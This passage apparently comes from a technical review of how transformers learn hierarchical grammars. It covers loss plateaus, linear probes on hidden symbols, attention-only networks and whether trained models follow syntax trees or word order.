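At the first plateau, the model uses only the last two tokens it can see. After "a b", an average of two tokens complete a three-way rule, and two complete a two-way rule that starts with "b". If these were always four different tokens with equal chances, the loss would be ln 4, or 1.39. But some tokens fit both kinds of rule, and these are twice as likely, which makes the guess slightly easier. With v = 8 symbols and f = 1/4 of all combinations valid, Parley's estimate is

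ln(vf) + (1 − f) ln 2 = 1.21

If a model had the information that the last three tokens formed a single phrase, it could ignore the two-way rules, and its loss would be ln(vf), or 0.69. Both formulas use the average number of fitting tokens in place of the actual number, which is a rough approximation when the average is only two. Without that simplification, the same derivation gives about 1.3 and 0.9.

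For the later plateaus, Parley uses a formula from Cagnetta and Wyart (2024), in *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*. If N symbols could stand above the last phrase, the average number of tokens that could end it is

1 + (v − 1)(16N − 1)/(v³ − 1)

The 1 counts the correct token, and the rest counts other tokens that fit by chance. Starting from N = 8, applying the formula twice gives 1.59 tokens, and applying it a third time gives 1.33. The logarithms of these numbers are upper limits on the loss.

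| Stage | What the model can use | Calculated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | the last two visible tokens, without knowing where the phrase begins | about 1.3 |
| 1b | the same tokens, knowing that they belong to a three-token phrase | about 0.9 |
| 2 | the hidden symbols of the two phrases before the last one | at most 0.46 |
| 3 | hidden symbols from the whole sentence | at most 0.29 |

To reach stage 1b, the model must detect that the three tokens before the last phrase also form a valid phrase. Two valid triples in a row rarely occur by chance, so the last one is probably genuine. Stage 2 repeats the trigram step one level up. Two hidden symbols limit what the third can be, which limits the last token.

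The model therefore learns n-gram statistics first and then builds nested structure on them, much as the two-layer model of natural text learned bigrams before longer patterns. The loss is good evidence for this order, because no model can get below the trigram plateau without using more than the previous two tokens, and at stage 3 the predictions are close to the best possible.

### What the probes find in each layer

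Parley trained linear probes to read the hidden symbol of a phrase from the residual stream at the phrase's last token. The symbol just before the final phrase became readable at stage 1b, the one before that at stage 2, and the symbol above the first nine tokens at stage 3. In both the 6-layer and 12-layer models, the probes reached their highest accuracy by the middle layer.

Other probes predicted the answer itself from the final position after each layer. Early in training, their loss stopped falling after the first few layers, but in fully trained models it kept falling throughout the second half of the network. Parley interprets the first half as the inside pass and the second half as the outside pass.

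Models trained only on three-way trees were organised differently. In three-layer models, the answer could be read out with the quality of stage 1b after the first layer, stage 2 after the second and stage 3 after the third. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) describes a similar result by Zhou and colleagues, who found that the upward pass is enough when the tree is fixed and that the downward pass shrinks to a single final layer. On varying trees, Parley's three-layer models never reached the last plateau, even with a wider residual stream and about 10 million training steps. He suggests that four layers may be the minimum, but a failure of training doesn't prove that no suitable weights exist.

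The evidence for the algorithm is weaker than the evidence for the stages. Any method that makes optimal predictions will match the inside-outside algorithm's output, and Parley did not ablate or patch anything. His probes can read the hidden symbols, but nesting depth was also readable in the bracket models described earlier, and their final step apparently didn't need it. A direct test would replace the vector at the end of a phrase with one from a sentence that has a different hidden symbol, and check whether the prediction changes as the grammar requires.

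The grammar also differs from brackets in that each level has its own symbols. Every token is therefore exactly three levels down, and no phrase contains another of its own kind. The experiment varies where phrases begin and end, but not how deeply they nest.

### Attention without feed-forward blocks

In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) trained attention-only networks on a simpler version of this task, in which the tree always has the same shape. Every symbol splits in two, and each sentence has 16 tokens. The networks had four layers and no residual stream, so each layer replaced the vectors instead of adding to them. Cagnetta and Wyart had found that removing the feed-forward blocks, residual connections and normalisation did not harm performance on such data.

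The loss again fell in steps, to the levels of ideal 2-gram, 4-gram, 8-gram and 16-gram models. The network can't have stored a table of 16-grams, because a grammar with 24 symbols per level and 6 rules per symbol has about 10^13 different sentences. Cagnetta and Wyart's theory predicts that about 9 million examples are enough if the network learns to treat all token pairs from the same hidden symbol alike.

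The theory also explains why networks learn short n-grams first. Tokens that are further apart in the tree are more weakly correlated, so a network needs more examples to detect the correlation. With six rules per symbol, each further level takes 36 times as many examples. *How transformers learn structured data* (2024) reports that transformers trained to fill in masked tokens also learn short-range structure before long-range structure.

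To see what the networks had learned, Cagnetta and colleagues changed the sentences in two ways. They either replaced a hidden symbol and everything below it, or kept the symbol and expanded it with a different rule, which can change all its tokens without changing their role. Late in training, the first change altered the network's final vector and the second barely did, so the vector depends mainly on the hidden symbol rather than on which tokens express it. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the network's prediction is a linear function of that vector.

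In a fixed tree, however, a token's position determines which phrase it belongs to, so these networks never have to find the phrases. Their heads can also attend in both directions. No published study appears to have trained attention-only networks on grammars with varying trees, so whether attention alone can learn to parse them remains open.

### Do trained models run a parsing algorithm?

Zhao and colleagues showed how to build a transformer that runs the inside-outside algorithm, using roughly two layers per word. For a grammar of English with 1,600 symbols and sentences of 25 words, the transformer needs about 50 layers with 1,600 heads each. An approximate version needs only 15 heads per layer. Its trees score 71 out of 100 on a standard measure of agreement with the correct trees, compared with 79 for the exact algorithm.

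They then trained models to fill in masked words in artificial text from this grammar. The text has English syntax but no coherent meaning, so a probe can't use meaning to guess the structure. Linear probes recovered trees with a score of 71 from a 12-layer model, 70 from a 3-layer model and 63 from a 1-layer model. The algorithm itself scored 82, and probes on the word embeddings alone scored below 41.

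These results show that the models compute a good deal of syntactic information, but the 3-layer model can't be running the published construction, which needs far more layers. The probes may be detecting an approximation that takes less computation. Zhao and colleagues also used probes to predict the probability the algorithm assigned to each stretch of words being a phrase. For stretches of ten words in the 12-layer model, the correlation was 0.51 with a linear probe and 0.77 with a small neural network, so this information is harder to read with a linear probe.

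Allen-Zhu and Li studied 12-layer models that read from left to right, as Parley's do. Their grammars had seven levels and produced strings of several hundred tokens. In the hardest one, with only three symbols per level, probes identified the hidden symbols with 93 to 100 per cent accuracy in a model that used relative positions, compared with 45 to 71 per cent in a model with random weights. Heads also tended to attend from the end of one phrase to the end of a neighbouring one, even after the researchers subtracted the average attention at each distance. A dynamic programming algorithm would need this link to combine two phrases into a larger one. *An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) constructs a transformer that works this way and stores the intermediate results in its neurons.

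But another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments shows that models can parse without this attention pattern. They trained a model whose heads always averaged over fixed windows of recent tokens. Probes read the hidden symbols from it just as well. Its predictions were closer to the true probabilities than those of the standard GPT-2 design, but not as close as those of the model with relative positions. Since its attention weights didn't depend on the text, its feed-forward blocks must have done most of the parsing. Allen-Zhu and Li say that identifying the specific algorithm a model uses is nearly impossible.

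### Following the tree or the word order

A model can also predict well without using the tree if a simpler rule fits its training data. If it has to put "The dogs near the cats barked" into the present tense, it gets "bark" whether it uses the subject, "dogs", or the nearest noun, "cats". Only a sentence such as "The dogs near the cat barked" separates the two rules, because the subject gives "bark" and the nearest noun gives "barks".

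In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained models on data that fitted both rules and tested them on sentences that only the tree rule gets right. Accuracy on these test sentences kept rising long after the models had mastered the ordinary ones. Average accuracy on the test sentences was below 50 per cent when accuracy on ordinary sentences levelled off, but longer training raised it to nearly 80 per cent on verb tense and nearly 90 per cent on a second task, turning statements into questions. Models trained on nested brackets showed the same delayed improvement on strings with new patterns of opening and closing.

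On the two English tasks, models of medium depth did best. Two-layer and ten-layer models seldom or never learned the tree rule, which may explain why earlier studies of very shallow or very deep models reported failure. Murty and colleagues also measured how closely each model's internal computation resembled a tree. Even in models that failed the test, the best-fitting trees were close to the correct syntax. Recovering a tree from a model therefore doesn't show that the model will follow it on new sentences.

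Later studies looked for the cause in the training data. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) tests whether models choose whichever grammar explains the training sentences more simply. Cagnetta and Wyart cite it as evidence that transformers don't consistently prefer a hierarchical explanation when one based on word order also fits. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) argues that earlier work credited the architecture or the training objective and overlooked the effect of the training sentences. If that is right, a two-layer model may follow word order as much because of limits in its training text as because it has only two layers.
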